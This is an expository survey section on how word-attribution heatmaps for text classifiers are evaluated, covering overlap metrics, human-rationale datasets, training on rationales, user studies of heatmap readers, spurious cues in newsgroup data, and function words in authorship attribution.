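Suppose an annotator reads "Most of the crew felt sick in orbit, and NASA has no cure for it" and marks "crew", "orbit" and "NASA" as evidence for sci.space. A method highlights "of", "the", "orbit" and "NASA". Two words are on both lists, so

precision = 2 shared words / 4 highlighted words = 0.50

recall = 2 shared words / 3 marked words = 0.67

F1 = 2 × 0.50 × 0.67 / (0.50 + 0.67) = 0.57

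F1 is an average of precision and recall that stays low if either is low, so a method can't get a high score by highlighting the whole text.

These formulas need a cut-off between highlighted and other words. Average precision avoids this by using the method's full ranking of the words. Suppose the ranking starts with "the", "orbit", "NASA", "of" and "crew", and the annotator marked only "orbit", "NASA" and "crew". The precision down to each marked word is 1/2, 2/3 and 3/5, which averages 0.59. Random rankings score close to the share of words that the annotator marked, so a score means little unless it is compared with that share.

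Researchers can score two annotators against each other in the same way. They often report Cohen's kappa as well, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a second annotator marks only "orbit" and "NASA", the two people agree on 14 of the 15 words, or 0.933. But because most words are unmarked, two people who marked three and two words at random would agree on 0.72 of the words on average. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement and is (0.933 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72), or about 0.76.

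DeYoung and colleagues report these averages for six of their datasets (CoS-E consists of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge):

| Dataset | Annotators per text | Texts | Kappa | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 3 | 199 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| CoS-E | 2 | 100 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Movie Reviews | 2 | 96 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| MultiRC | 2 | 99 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| e-SNLI | 3 | 9,807 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
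| FEVER | 2 | 24 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

They describe the agreement as substantial or better, but some of these figures overstate it. For BoolQ, e-SNLI and the film reviews, they compared each person's marks with a majority vote that included those same marks. The film reviews had only two annotators, and the average recall of 0.99 and precision of 0.69 suggest that a word entered the "majority" only if both people had marked it. Recall is then close to 1 however much the annotators disagree. The precision is more informative, since it means that about 69 percent of the words one person marked were also marked by the other. An attribution method that matched one annotator with an F1 of 0.7 would do about as well as another person.

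### Agreement for a CNN, an LSTM and BERT

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, compared six attribution methods on three kinds of classifier: a CNN with max-pooling, an LSTM and BERT. They used e-SNLI, film reviews and tweets labelled positive, negative or neutral, and trained five copies of each classifier. They also ran the methods on untrained copies with random weights.

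The table gives the average precision for one method, gradient times input, with a word's score taken as the length of its list of products:

| Classifier | e-SNLI, trained | e-SNLI, untrained | Films, trained | Films, untrained | Tweets, trained | Tweets, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| CNN | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
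| LSTM | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Random scores, no classifier | 0.30 | – | 0.08 | – | 0.57 | – |

Scores for different datasets aren't comparable. Annotators marked about half the words in a tweet, but only about 56 of the 835 words in an average film review, so a high score is much easier to get on the tweets.

Atanasova and colleagues conclude that a classifier's highlights agree more with those marked by people when the classifier is more accurate, because BERT was the most accurate on all three tasks and usually had the highest agreement. Their results include exceptions. On the tweets, agreement for the CNN was 0.82 with plain gradients, higher than for BERT with any method. On e-SNLI, the LSTM was slightly more accurate than the CNN, but its highlights agreed less with the annotators' highlights.

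How word scores are calculated can matter more than the type of classifier. When Atanasova and colleagues averaged the products for each word instead of taking their length, BERT's agreement on e-SNLI fell from 0.62 to 0.36. Averaging gradients also hurt BERT's results in Bastings and colleagues' tests.

### What a match or a mismatch can mean

An overlap score compares highlights with human marks, and the classifier's actual use of the words doesn't enter the formula. For "orbit", which the annotator marked, there are four possibilities:

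| | The method highlights "orbit" | The method doesn't highlight "orbit" |
|---|---|---|
| **The classifier relied on "orbit"** | The method is right, and overlap rises | The method is wrong, and overlap falls |
| **The classifier didn't rely on "orbit"** | The method is wrong, and overlap rises | The method is right, and overlap falls |

The overlap score is the same in both rows of a column, so it can't show whether the method is right. Similarly, the annotator left "the" unmarked, so highlighting it lowers precision whether or not the classifier relied on it.

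Low overlap may therefore mean that the method is faithful and the classifier uses other evidence. Zhou and colleagues point out that a classifier can reach high accuracy through subtle grammatical habits in the texts, which annotators would rarely mark. Highlights on function words would then be correct but still count as errors, like the highlight on "Kolstad" in Poerner and colleagues' example.

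High overlap can be just as misleading, because a method that coloured topical words whatever the classifier did would match people's annotations quite well. Real methods can have a weaker form of this fault. On the film reviews, gradient times input matched the annotations almost equally well for trained and untrained LSTMs (0.110 and 0.107, compared with 0.079 for random scores). The small advantage over random scores can't come from what the LSTM learned. It might come from position, if an LSTM's gradients are larger near the end of a text and reviewers tend to give their verdict there, but Atanasova and colleagues didn't test this. The trained LSTM also classified long reviews poorly, so there may have been little to explain.

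Methods can also rank differently on agreement with people and on faithfulness. Atanasova and colleagues masked the words of each text in steps of 10 percent, starting with the highest scores, and measured the classifier's average performance, where lower figures indicate a more faithful explanation. For the CNN on tweets, sampled Shapley values agreed with people slightly better than gradient times input did (0.79 against 0.77), but did far worse in the masking test (65 against 36). This is surprising for a method that itself works by removing words, so the result may not hold for Shapley values in general.

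DeYoung and colleagues found a similar reversal on the film reviews. Attention matched the annotators better than LIME, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.42 against 0.28. But LIME had higher comprehensiveness, 0.19 against 0.13, so the classifier depended more on the words LIME chose. On MultiRC and CoS-E, the method that matched the annotators better also had lower comprehensiveness. On FEVER and e-SNLI, LIME scored higher on both measures, so highlights that match the annotators better aren't always less faithful.

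An overlap score can be high even when a method's word scores contain no information, and one of ERASER's results is probably an example. On the medical articles, attention got 0.506 for overlap and random scores got 0.014, but deleting attention's top words affected the output no more than deleting random ones. A likely explanation is that attention gave every word practically the same score. All words then tie, and the precision-recall curve has only two points. Precision is 1 by convention where the method selects nothing, and 0.014 where it selects everything. The area under a straight line between these points is (1 + 0.014)/2 = 0.507, which is close to attention's score.

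To find out which row of the two-by-two table applies, researchers need separate evidence about the classifier, such as a deletion test or a planted cue. Deletion tests don't always give a clear answer, because different measures can rank different highlights best, as Shanklin and colleagues proved. Once a method has passed suitable tests on a given classifier, researchers can use its overlap with human rationales to see how closely the classifier's evidence resembles the evidence people would use.

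### Whether human rationales are enough for a classifier

Using human rationales as the standard assumes that they contain what a classifier needs. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, tested this on six datasets with RoBERTa. They compared its accuracy in three conditions:

- trained and tested on full texts
- trained on full texts and tested on the human rationales alone
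- trained and tested on the human rationales alone

On four of the six datasets, RoBERTa was more accurate in at least one rationale-only condition than with the full texts. Carton and colleagues judge the rationales to be strong for FEVER, MultiRC and the film reviews, mixed for e-SNLI, and poor for short film snippets and for Wikipedia comments that might contain personal attacks. An algorithm derived the snippet rationales from people's sentiment ratings of individual phrases, rather than from evidence people had marked directly.

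On e-SNLI, RoBERTa's accuracy fell when it saw only the rationales at test time, but rose markedly when it had also trained on them. Part of this gain may come from the annotation rules, because they make the marks differ by label. Rationales cover nearly 40 percent of the words when the first sentence implies the second, but only 16 percent when the label is "neither". In ERASER's version, the marks for "neither" are also confined to the second sentence. A classifier could learn these patterns without understanding the words. A similar pattern should have helped with the Wikipedia comments, where harmless comments have almost no marked words, but apparently it didn't. However, only 1,049 comments had rationales, so the classifier had little to learn from.

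A mismatch can arise in several ways. One claim in FEVER says that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The annotator marked the sentence with the release date but not the one with the album's title, and RoBERTa's confidence fell almost to zero with only the marked text as input. In a Wikipedia comment with two insults, the annotator marked only one, so deleting the marked words barely changed the output. In e-SNLI, "sits" and "laying" are enough for a person to see that two descriptions of a man contradict each other, but they weren't enough for RoBERTa. The first two mismatches come from gaps in the human marks, while the third more likely comes from a limit of the classifier.

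In five of the six datasets, human rationales preserved RoBERTa's output less well than that of logistic regression or a random forest, which are simpler classifiers, so a more accurate classifier doesn't necessarily need less context. Carton and colleagues also removed random parts of each rationale. For the film reviews, the snippets and the comments, the remaining words often supported the label about as well as the full rationale, which suggests that annotators had marked redundant evidence. A faithful method might highlight only the few words that a classifier used, and would then lose recall for omitting others that annotators marked.

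Carton and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't simply treat human rationales as a gold standard. This conclusion fits Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against using human opinion to test faithfulness.

### Training classifiers on human rationales

If a classifier uses evidence that people reject, a developer can train it on people's rationales as well as the labels. The developer might hope this makes it rely less on words like "henry" and do better on data from other sources.

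ERASER tests this with rationale models, the select-then-classify design that Zhou and colleagues tried on the beer reviews. On e-SNLI, training the selector on human rationales raised its token F1 from 0.38 to 0.69, but label F1 rose only from 0.90 to 0.92. On the film reviews, both scores fell slightly. Training can thus bring the words a model selects much closer to those people mark without making the model much better at the task.

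Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, report that learning from rationales, the words people mark as evidence, "has proven elusive in practice". They argue that copying these marks as closely as possible isn't always the best goal, partly because some rationales contain too little information. Training methods designed around this improved accuracy on three datasets, including by 3 percent on MultiRC.

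Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, ran a broader comparison with 14 versions of six datasets and four transformers of similar size. During training, they added a penalty for differences between the human marks and the attention weights in the last layer:

total loss = loss for the wrong label + loss for attention that differs from the marks

At test time, the models received ordinary texts without marks. The table counts the task versions in which the F1 score for the labels improved on average, and those in which the improvement was also consistent over the three training runs:

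| Model | Improved on average | Improved consistently |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Pythia | 7 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| ModernBERT | 8 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| GPT-Neo | 6 of 14 | 0 of 14 |

In total, 10 of the 56 attempts gave consistent improvements, and three runs are too few to be confident even about those. The best result came from BERT on arguments about topics that weren't in its training texts, where rationales raised its F1 score for recognising arguments by 14 percent, compared with 1 percent for familiar topics. None of the other three models showed a consistent gain on this task.

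Earlier results are also mixed on whether guidance from rationales helps models on unfamiliar data. According to Kamp and colleagues, Stacey and colleagues (2022) used this guidance to improve models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, on both familiar and unfamiliar data. Ferreira and colleagues (2025) found that it doesn't necessarily help on unfamiliar data.

Kamp and colleagues suggest two reasons why accuracy might not rise. The model may already use the words that people marked, or the rationales may steer it away from shortcuts that had raised its score on the original dataset. In the second case, the model would have improved even though its score had not, as when scikit-learn's classifier lost accuracy after its developers removed the e-mail addresses. Only a test on data without those shortcuts could show this improvement, so a result on new topics is more informative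 than one on the original test set.

They also found that, in a hate speech dataset with several annotators per text, training on every word that any annotator had marked mostly worked better than training on only the words that all of them had marked. The data didn't support their expectation that rationales would help most when the marked words alone were enough for a model's prediction.

Training on attention makes the attention weights resemble human marks, so highlights made from those weights will have a high overlap with the marks by design. The classifier could still rely on "the" while attending to "orbit", as the LSTM probably did with neighbouring words in the beer reviews. To find out whether the training changed the evidence the model uses, and not just the heatmap, a developer would have to test the retrained model by deletion or with a planted cue.

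### Language models that mark their own evidence

A user can also ask a language model to classify a text and list the words behind its answer. This needs no access to the model's internals and takes little more computation than the classification alone. The model generates the list as it generates any other text, so no formula defines what each word contributed, as one would for a usual attribution score. The model has also learned from a great deal of writing in which people give reasons. It could name "orbit" and "NASA" because people would name those words, even if something else determined its classification.

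Kamp and colleagues report that Fayyaz and colleagues (2024) found attribution methods to be more faithful to language models than the explanations the models gave when asked, and to agree better with human rationales. Language models have changed a lot since 2024, and newer ones may well produce lists of influential words that look more human. That alone would only move the lists into the left-hand column of the two-by-two table for words like "orbit", and the row would still be unknown.

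Deleting the listed words and asking the model to classify the text again is a partial test of whether it used them. The model may have used "orbit" and still give the same label without it, because "NASA" is enough. Planting the evidence would be a harder test. One could train a language model on versions of the beer reviews in which only the articles reveal the label, then ask it which words it used. A faithful answer would be "the" or "a", while words such as "delicious" and "watery" would be wrong even though most people would expect them.

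## Experiments with people who read the highlights

Researchers test what people learn from heatmaps by showing them to readers and setting a task, because overlap with human marks doesn't measure this. Readers may have to guess what a classifier will output, judge which of two classifiers is sounder, or classify the texts themselves with the heatmap as an aid. Doing well at one task doesn't guarantee doing well at another. Lai and colleagues point out that an explanation may help people infer a classifier's output without helping them make better decisions. For example, someone who learns that an SVM treats "henry" as a sign of sci.space can predict its output more accurately, but won't get better at recognising posts about space.

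### Guessing the classifier's output

Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, asked crowd workers to guess the output of a small neural network. It classified film reviews as positive or negative, and newsgroup posts as coming from a Christian or an atheist group. The workers saw each text with 10 or 20 words highlighted. The instructions included cases where the network was wrong, so that workers knew to guess its output rather than the correct label. They made 15,300 guesses in all, and these are the percentages that were right:

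| How the words were chosen | Film reviews | Newsgroup posts |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 52.2 | 61.6 |
| LIME, 500 copies | 79.8 | 74.0 |
| LIME, 5,000 copies | 85.1 | 76.1 |
| Leaving out one word | 86.8 | 74.4 |
| Gradient, with its sign | 85.1 | 79.0 |

When the network classified a text correctly, workers could guess its label by reading the text and ignoring the highlights, so its mistakes are a better test of the highlights. For positive film reviews that the network misclassified as negative, workers guessed its label correctly 35.5 percent of the time with ten random words highlighted, and 78.1 percent of the time when the words were chosen by leaving out one word at a time. But for correctly classified posts from one of the two newsgroups, the leave-one-out method did no better than random highlights (65.2 against 66.4 percent).

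One e-mail from the atheist group shows that highlights can pass a deletion test and still not help readers guess a model's output. The highlighted words included "thank", "mail", "seminary", "before" and "during", all of them more common in the Christian group. The network confidently chose the Christian group, and deleting a small share of the words changed its output. Most workers still guessed atheism, because the text was clearly about atheism and they had no way of knowing that "before" and "during" counted as Christian words. Nguyen suggests also showing the evidence against the predicted class and how often each word occurs in each group.

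A deletion score is a poor substitute for a test with readers. On the film reviews, workers guessed better when the highlights had better deletion scores, but the correlations were only between 0.08 and 0.37. For the correctly classified posts mentioned above, the relationship was reversed. Nguyen calls the correlations moderate, but they seem weaker than that. Even a formula that combined a deletion score with the network's confidence and the type of prediction explained less than a fifth of the variation in the workers' accuracy on film reviews.

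Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, prevented readers from relying on the text by hiding it. Participants saw only the three words or phrases that a method ranked highest for a CNN's confident prediction, and guessed the class from those. One CNN classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative, and another classified abstracts of scientific papers as computer science, mathematics or physics. A method scored 1 for a confident guess that matched the CNN's output and 0.5 for an unsure one, lost the same amounts for wrong guesses, and got 0 if the participant had no preference. Some of the average scores were:

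| Method | Amazon reviews | Abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, words | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| LRP, phrases | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| LRP, words | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Random phrases | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Random words | 0.06 | 0.07 |

LIME's lead doesn't show that it was more faithful than LRP. People can only guess the class from words that obviously belong to it, so highlighting "the" wouldn't help them even if the model relied on it. LRP also explained the raw class score instead of a probability, so it could highlight words that raised the scores of all classes equally, which didn't help readers choose between them.

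LIME did almost as well when the CNN was wrong, scoring 0.64 on both datasets. This is useful to a developer who wants to know why the CNN made a mistake, but it also means that LIME can find convincing words for a wrong answer, which matters to someone deciding whether to believe the CNN.

### Choosing the better classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people could recognise a classifier that relies on spurious cues. They trained two SVMs to separate Christian from atheist newsgroup posts. One learned from the original posts, whose headers contain words such as "Posting" that help to separate the groups but have nothing to do with religion. For the other, they first removed many words that would be useless elsewhere. They then collected 819 web pages on each subject to see how well the SVMs worked on new data:

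| SVM | Accuracy on newsgroup posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The worse of the two SVMs had the higher accuracy on the newsgroup posts. The participants instead used highlights to choose the SVM that they thought would do better in the real world. They looked at up to six posts, with up to six words highlighted for each SVM. They were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and knew the basics about religion but were not experts in machine learning.

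Ribeiro and colleagues compared LIME with a greedy deletion method similar to SEDC. They picked the posts at random or with an algorithm that looks for posts whose highlights together cover many important words without repetition. Each of the four combinations had 100 participants. People were good at finding the better SVM with all four combinations, and did best with LIME and posts chosen by the algorithm.

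However, the researchers had made the better SVM by removing words that were no use as evidence of religion, so judging the highlighted words by plausibility was bound to work. The result still supports LIME, because a method that highlighted topical words regardless of what the classifier did would have made the two SVMs look alike.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni set a harder version of this task. For the Amazon reviews, the weaker of their two CNNs had too little training and an F1 score of 0.81, compared with 0.90 for the better one. The best of seven methods for helping people tell the two CNNs apart scored 0.07 on the scale from −1 to 1, which was not significantly better than random highlights. For the abstracts, the weaker CNN had learned each subject from one specialism, such as quantum physics for physics. Here LRP's phrases helped a little when both CNNs had classified the abstract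 correctly (0.24), but not when both were wrong (−0.01).

Participants also used criteria unrelated to a classifier's quality. They tended to prefer the CNN with more highlighted text, and some rated a CNN lower because its highlights did not follow the structure of the sentence.

These results are compatible with Ribeiro's, because a header word looks wrong in an explanation of a post about religion, whereas an undertrained CNN may highlight reasonable words and weigh them badly. Ribeiro and colleagues got another positive result with an obvious cue when they trained an image classifier to tell wolves from huskies on photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. Before seeing heatmaps, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible feature. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. No group looked at the photographs twice without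 heatmaps, so some of the change may come from having more time to think. Snow is also easy to see in a heatmap, unlike the blurred backgrounds that Adebayo and colleagues planted.

### Deleting the words that readers reject

In their other text experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues asked readers to help improve the worse SVM. Ten Mechanical Turk workers each looked at ten posts with ten highlighted words per post, and marked the words they thought the SVM should not use. For each worker, the researchers deleted the marked words from the training data and trained a new SVM. They then showed the highlights from each of these ten SVMs to five new workers, which led to 50 SVMs, and a last round produced 250.

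Average accuracy on the religious web pages rose, although the workers didn't know those pages existed. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, so each final SVM needed about 11 minutes of human work. The workers deleted an average of 200 words over the three rounds when the algorithm chose the posts, compared with 157 when the posts were random. The algorithm's choices also led to more accurate SVMs. At least half of the workers had selected 174 of the 200 words, and all of them had selected 68.

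This is good evidence that deleting words people reject can improve a classifier on new data. It also supports the claim that the highlighted words influenced the SVM, since deleting words it hardly used would have changed little. Repeating the process probably helped because a retrained SVM can replace one header word with another, which the next heatmaps may show. Ribeiro and colleagues don't report the effect of deleting 200 random words, but random deletion would be unlikely to target the headers.

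The method works only as well as readers can recognize good evidence. Most people can tell that "Posting" isn't a religious word. They would be less reliable with Riloff's news stories, where they might well delete "no" and lose the difference between "casualties" and "no casualties". In the next experiment, readers had almost no idea what good evidence looked like.

### Spotting fake hotel reviews

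Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from TripAdvisor apart from fake ones written by crowd workers. A linear SVM using bag-of-words features classified 87 percent of the test reviews correctly. For each kind of help, 80 participants judged 20 reviews each, after practising on three others. They earned a bonus for every correct answer.

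| Help from the SVM | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.1% |
| Predicted label | 61.9% |
| Predicted label and two similar reviews, one of each kind | 69.7% |
| Predicted label and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Predicted label and a statement that the SVM is about 87 percent accurate | 74.6% |

Highlights without the label helped only slightly compared with no help, and significantly less than the label without highlights. One reason is that the colours didn't show which class a word counted for. Lai and Tan coloured the ten words with the largest weights in shades of blue, whatever their class, because showing the class would have given away the label. Participants had to work out for themselves which class a highlighted word counted for. One noticed that "my" and "I" were frequent in the fake practice review and used this as a rule. Lai and Tan suspect that without the practice reviews,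 the highlights might not have helped at all.

Adding a heatmap to the label raised accuracy by 10.6 percentage points, which looks like a success for the highlights. But people could gain that much just by following the SVM more often. With the heatmap, they agreed with its label 78.7 percent of the time. If they had done so without any sense of when the SVM was right, their expected accuracy would have been

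0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 = 0.71

where the second product covers the cases in which they rejected a wrong label. Their real accuracy was 0.725, so the heatmap can have helped very little in telling good predictions from bad ones. Lai and Tan's own comparison agrees with this. Participants followed correct labels more often than incorrect ones in every condition, but with the real heatmap the difference was not statistically significant.

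Lai and Tan also highlighted random words. People then agreed with the SVM 73.4 percent of the time, significantly more often than when they saw only its label. The real heatmap increased agreement further, so the choice of words mattered, but part of its effect came from the mere presence of highlights. Stating the SVM's accuracy had a similar effect. People followed the SVM more often when told it was 50 percent accurate than when told nothing about its accuracy, unless the statement added that this meant 5 correct answers out of 10.

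Trusting the classifier more helped participants in this experiment because the SVM was much better than they were. If a classifier is worse than its users, the same heatmap could lower their accuracy.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found that highlights helped little when a CNN was unsure. Participants saw the predicted class, the probabilities, and the top evidence for and against, but not the text, and had to guess the true class. They mostly went along with the CNN, whatever the highlights were. On Amazon reviews, the score with LRP's phrases, one of the better options, was 0.60 when the CNN was right and −0.43 when it was wrong, compared with 0.53 and −0.43 with random words.

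### How readers misread the colours

A faithful heatmap can also leave a false impression, because people don't judge a word's importance by its colour alone. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowd workers 150 short sentences from reviews and asked them to rate how important a given word had been to the model, from 1 to 7. The researchers had coloured the words at random, so if long words got higher ratings than short ones with the same colour, the difference had to come from the readers.

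Colour had by far the strongest effect on the ratings, as it should, but ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues think ratings rose because longer words have a larger coloured area. Readers also gave the same colour lower ratings in longer sentences and higher ratings on words with a strong positive or negative meaning. They were partly reporting what they themselves would have found important. One participant, for example, rated a red full stop only 3 because it wasn't clear why a full stop would matter.

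Word length also affected ratings in a German study with a fact-checking task, and in one where the colours came from integrated gradients. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced the effect on longer Wikipedia texts, with both random colours and SHAP scores. Since the effect appears even with random colours, it should also apply to heatmaps of large language models. It is less clear whether the results on guessing and decision-making apply to these models, because Nguyen's network, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's CNNs and Lai and Tan's SVM were all much simpler than they are.

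"The" and "of" are short, have no emotional meaning and seem irrelevant to most tasks, so readers probably underestimate their importance when they are highlighted. But if a post contains twenty highlighted copies of "the", the amount of colour might make readers overestimate its importance instead. Schuff and colleagues' English study can't show which effect is stronger, because they left out sentences that repeat a word.

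They also tried two remedies. Bar charts, with one fixed-width bar for each word, removed the effect of word length but not most of the other distortions. Adjusting the colours to compensate for predicted misreadings stopped ratings from drifting over the session, but it distorted the effect of word length in a new way. The adjusted colours also no longer match the scores, so they could mislead a reader who had judged the original colours correctly.

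### Leaving function words out of the display

A developer could avoid puzzling readers by never colouring function words. This would probably help people guess a topic from a few highlighted words, since "the" is no clue to it, but it would also hide part of what the classifier does. In the earlier made-up example, twenty occurrences of "the" contributed more to an SVM's score than "orbit" did. If the software left out "the" and scaled the colours to the largest remaining score, "orbit" would be the darkest word in the post. A reader would conclude that the SVM relied mainly on "orbit" and would have no reason to look for a problem.

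Function words can also be the most useful part of a heatmap. Standard lists of them include "my" and "I", so the filter would have removed the pattern that Lai and Tan's participant discovered. It would also have removed "before" and "during" from Nguyen's e-mail. Those highlights confused people, but they correctly showed that the network had learned something odd.

Showing function words in context seems better than hiding them. In Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's guessing task, LRP's phrases did better than its single words on both datasets. In one of their examples, a CNN barely classified a review of a kitchen tool as positive, and LRP's top three words were "are", "not" and "6". (So LRP can highlight function words for a CNN as well as for an SVM.) LRP's top phrases included "not what I wanted", which shows that the CNN was counting a complaint as praise. A list that left out function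 words would not have shown "not" or the complaint.

If a display has to be short, it could show the total score of the hidden words beside the heatmap. But readers might overlook that number, since Lai and Tan's participants reacted only weakly to differences in stated accuracy.

Removing function words from the classifier's input, as scikit-learn's developers did, is different because the classifier then can't use them. A developer who considers function words bad evidence can remove them and then measure accuracy on data from another source, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with their web pages. If accuracy falls on that data, the words probably did provide evidence.

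## What highlights found in real datasets and classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues found the misleading header words in their dataset of posts about Christianity and atheism by looking at highlights. When they used LIME to explain a prediction by their SVM, which was 94 percent accurate, the highlighted words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re".

The SVM had a nonlinear kernel, so nobody could check LIME by looking up a weight for "Posting". A kernel is a formula for how similar two posts are. With the kernel that Ribeiro and colleagues used, the score is

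*s* = *a*₁*e*^(−*g* × *d*₁²) + … + *a*ₘ*e*^(−*g* × *d*ₘ²) + *b*

where *d*₁ to *d*ₘ are the distances between the new post and the *m* training posts, *a*₁ to *a*ₘ are numbers found by training, and *g* sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Adding a word to a post changes all the distances at once, and the effect on the score depends on the other words.

The researchers counted "Posting" in the training data and found it in 22 percent of the posts, 99 percent of which are in the atheism class. In 1,000 posts, that would be about 218 atheist posts and 2 Christian ones. Suppose the classes are the same size, and a program checks only for "Posting", a word unrelated to religion. If it answers "atheism" when it finds the word and "Christianity" otherwise, it gets 218 + 498 = 716 of the 1,000 right, or 72 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

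The count doesn't depend on LIME or the SVM, so it can confirm that the pattern the highlight suggests exists in the data and is strong enough for a classifier to learn. LIME's scores could be wrong, since they come from randomly altered copies of one post. The count alone wouldn't show that the SVM used "Posting", since many other words must also be more common in one class, but the count and the highlight together make a strong case that it did.

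A word's origin determines whether the pattern holds elsewhere. Newsgroup software adds header lines containing terms such as "NNTP-Posting-Host", which names the computer that sent a message, and "Re:", which marks a reply. Web pages about atheism lack these lines, which helps explain why an SVM trained on the original posts did so badly on those pages. Deleting the headers doesn't solve the whole problem, because the classifier then learns to use the names of prolific posters.

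Ribeiro and colleagues mention a similar case from medicine, in which patients' ID numbers were strongly correlated with the category a model had to predict. They argue that such a leak is very hard to notice in the raw data but easy to spot in an explanation that lists the ID. Someone who knows which feature to suspect can then check it with a simple count.

Counts are less conclusive for rare words. If two classes are equally common and a word unrelated to the label occurs in only three posts, the chance that all three are in the same class is 2 × (½)³ = ¼. Among 10,000 such words, about 2,500 would look like perfect cues.

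### Words that recur over 100 models

Highlights can also be accidental. Zhang and colleagues left stop words in their newsgroup data to see whether LIME would select any. Their classifier for electronics and cryptography posts was 92 percent accurate, but of the words LIME selected for one post, they considered only "information" informative. The classifier was a naive Bayes model, which gives each word a fixed weight based on how often it occurs in each class. Those weights would have shown whether the uninformative words came from the model or from LIME's sampling, but the study doesn't report them.

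Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions*, tried to filter out accidental highlights by training many models. They used 38,760 web pages that people had sorted into eight genres, such as how-to guides, discussions and opinion pieces. The classifier was XLM-R, a transformer that had already learned from text in many languages. Their method has three steps:

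1. Train XLM-R on a random 67 percent of the pages, then score the words of the other pages with integrated gradients.
2. For each genre, take the pages that the model classified correctly, keep the 20 highest-scoring words on each page and average each word's scores.
3. Repeat this 100 times with new random splits. Keep the words that were selected in more than 60 percent of the runs, and drop any that occur in five or fewer pages.

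Most of the lists look sensible. For discussions, the top words are "question", "faq", "forum" and "answer". On average, 82 of a genre's top 100 words aren't on any other genre's list. No word passed the 60 percent threshold for spoken texts. That genre had only about 200 pages in each test, and the models recognised it poorly, with an average F1 score of 26 percent.

The lists also include function words. "To" is among the top 15 words for how-to guides and was selected in all 100 runs, perhaps because titles such as "how to" are typical of the genre. Selection in every run is unlikely to be due to chance, though an analyst who saw "to" in a single heatmap might dismiss it as chance.

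Repetition can't remove a spurious cue that appears throughout the dataset, though. "Posting" would probably pass this filter, because almost any random split of the newsgroup posts would leave it concentrated in one class. The words selected in every run for narrative texts include "afp" and "reuters", which are news agencies, and "reddit" and "flickr". An agency's name is reasonable evidence of a news story, but "reddit" and "flickr" may come from the sharing buttons on news sites. Any two runs also share about two thirds of their training pages.

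Rönnqvist and colleagues describe the words that fail the filter as probably spurious, but the filter only removes words whose influence is unstable. To confirm that the stable words are signs of a genre, they cite similar keywords that earlier studies found with other methods. This is useful support, but a test on pages from another collection would be stronger. The method also takes much more computation, because it requires training 100 models instead of one.

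### Authorship

In authorship studies, researchers often hope to see function words highlighted. In 1964, Mosteller and Wallace published a study of twelve disputed *Federalist Papers*, written by either Alexander Hamilton or James Madison. Both men were arguing for the same constitution, so topical words were little help. But Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words, and Madison hardly used it at all. Mosteller and Wallace concluded that Madison very probably wrote the disputed essays. If the heatmap for a classifier doing this task highlighted "constitution" instead of "upon", that would be cause for concern.

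In *Authorship Attribution through Function Word Adjacency Networks*, Segarra, Eisen and Ribeiro (2014) even call function words independent of content. Their method uses pairs of these words. In "a swarm in May", "in" comes two places after "a", so it adds 0.8 to the strength of the link from "a" to "in". It would add 1 if it came immediately after "a", and 0.64 if three places after. The method compares the links in a disputed text with those in each candidate's known writing. A heatmap with one score per word couldn't show this evidence properly, because "a" counts only in relation to the function words that follow it.

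Segarra and colleagues leave out "he", "she", "I" and "you" because their use depends on the characters and on whether a story has a first-person narrator. This choice is sensible, but in making it they concede that some function words depend on content.

Lahiri and Mihalcea (2013), in *Authorship Attribution Using Word Network Features*, give figures for a large collection of 3,036 books by 142 authors. They tried several kinds of classifier on the frequencies of different sets of words. These are the best results:

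| Words whose frequencies the classifier received | Books assigned to the right author |
|---|---|
| 54 stop words | 58.6% |
| 174 stop words | 61.0% |
| 667 stop words | 70.1% |
| 123 words for moods | 46.5% |
| 1,000 most frequent words | 76.8% |

Always choosing the author with the most books would be right 3.2 percent of the time, so stop words carry a lot of information. But mood words, which are content words, also did far better than that. Each test book came from the same collection as the training books, and many authors keep to one genre and period, so the stop words may partly reflect the kind of book.

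Wang's survey *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift* (2023, with a current version covering work up to September 2026) examines what happens when the disputed text differs from the known writing in topic, genre or period. Wang argues that no feature is inherently independent of topic. Whether a function word identifies the author also depends on how the software encodes and compares word frequencies, and on which texts researchers use for the test.

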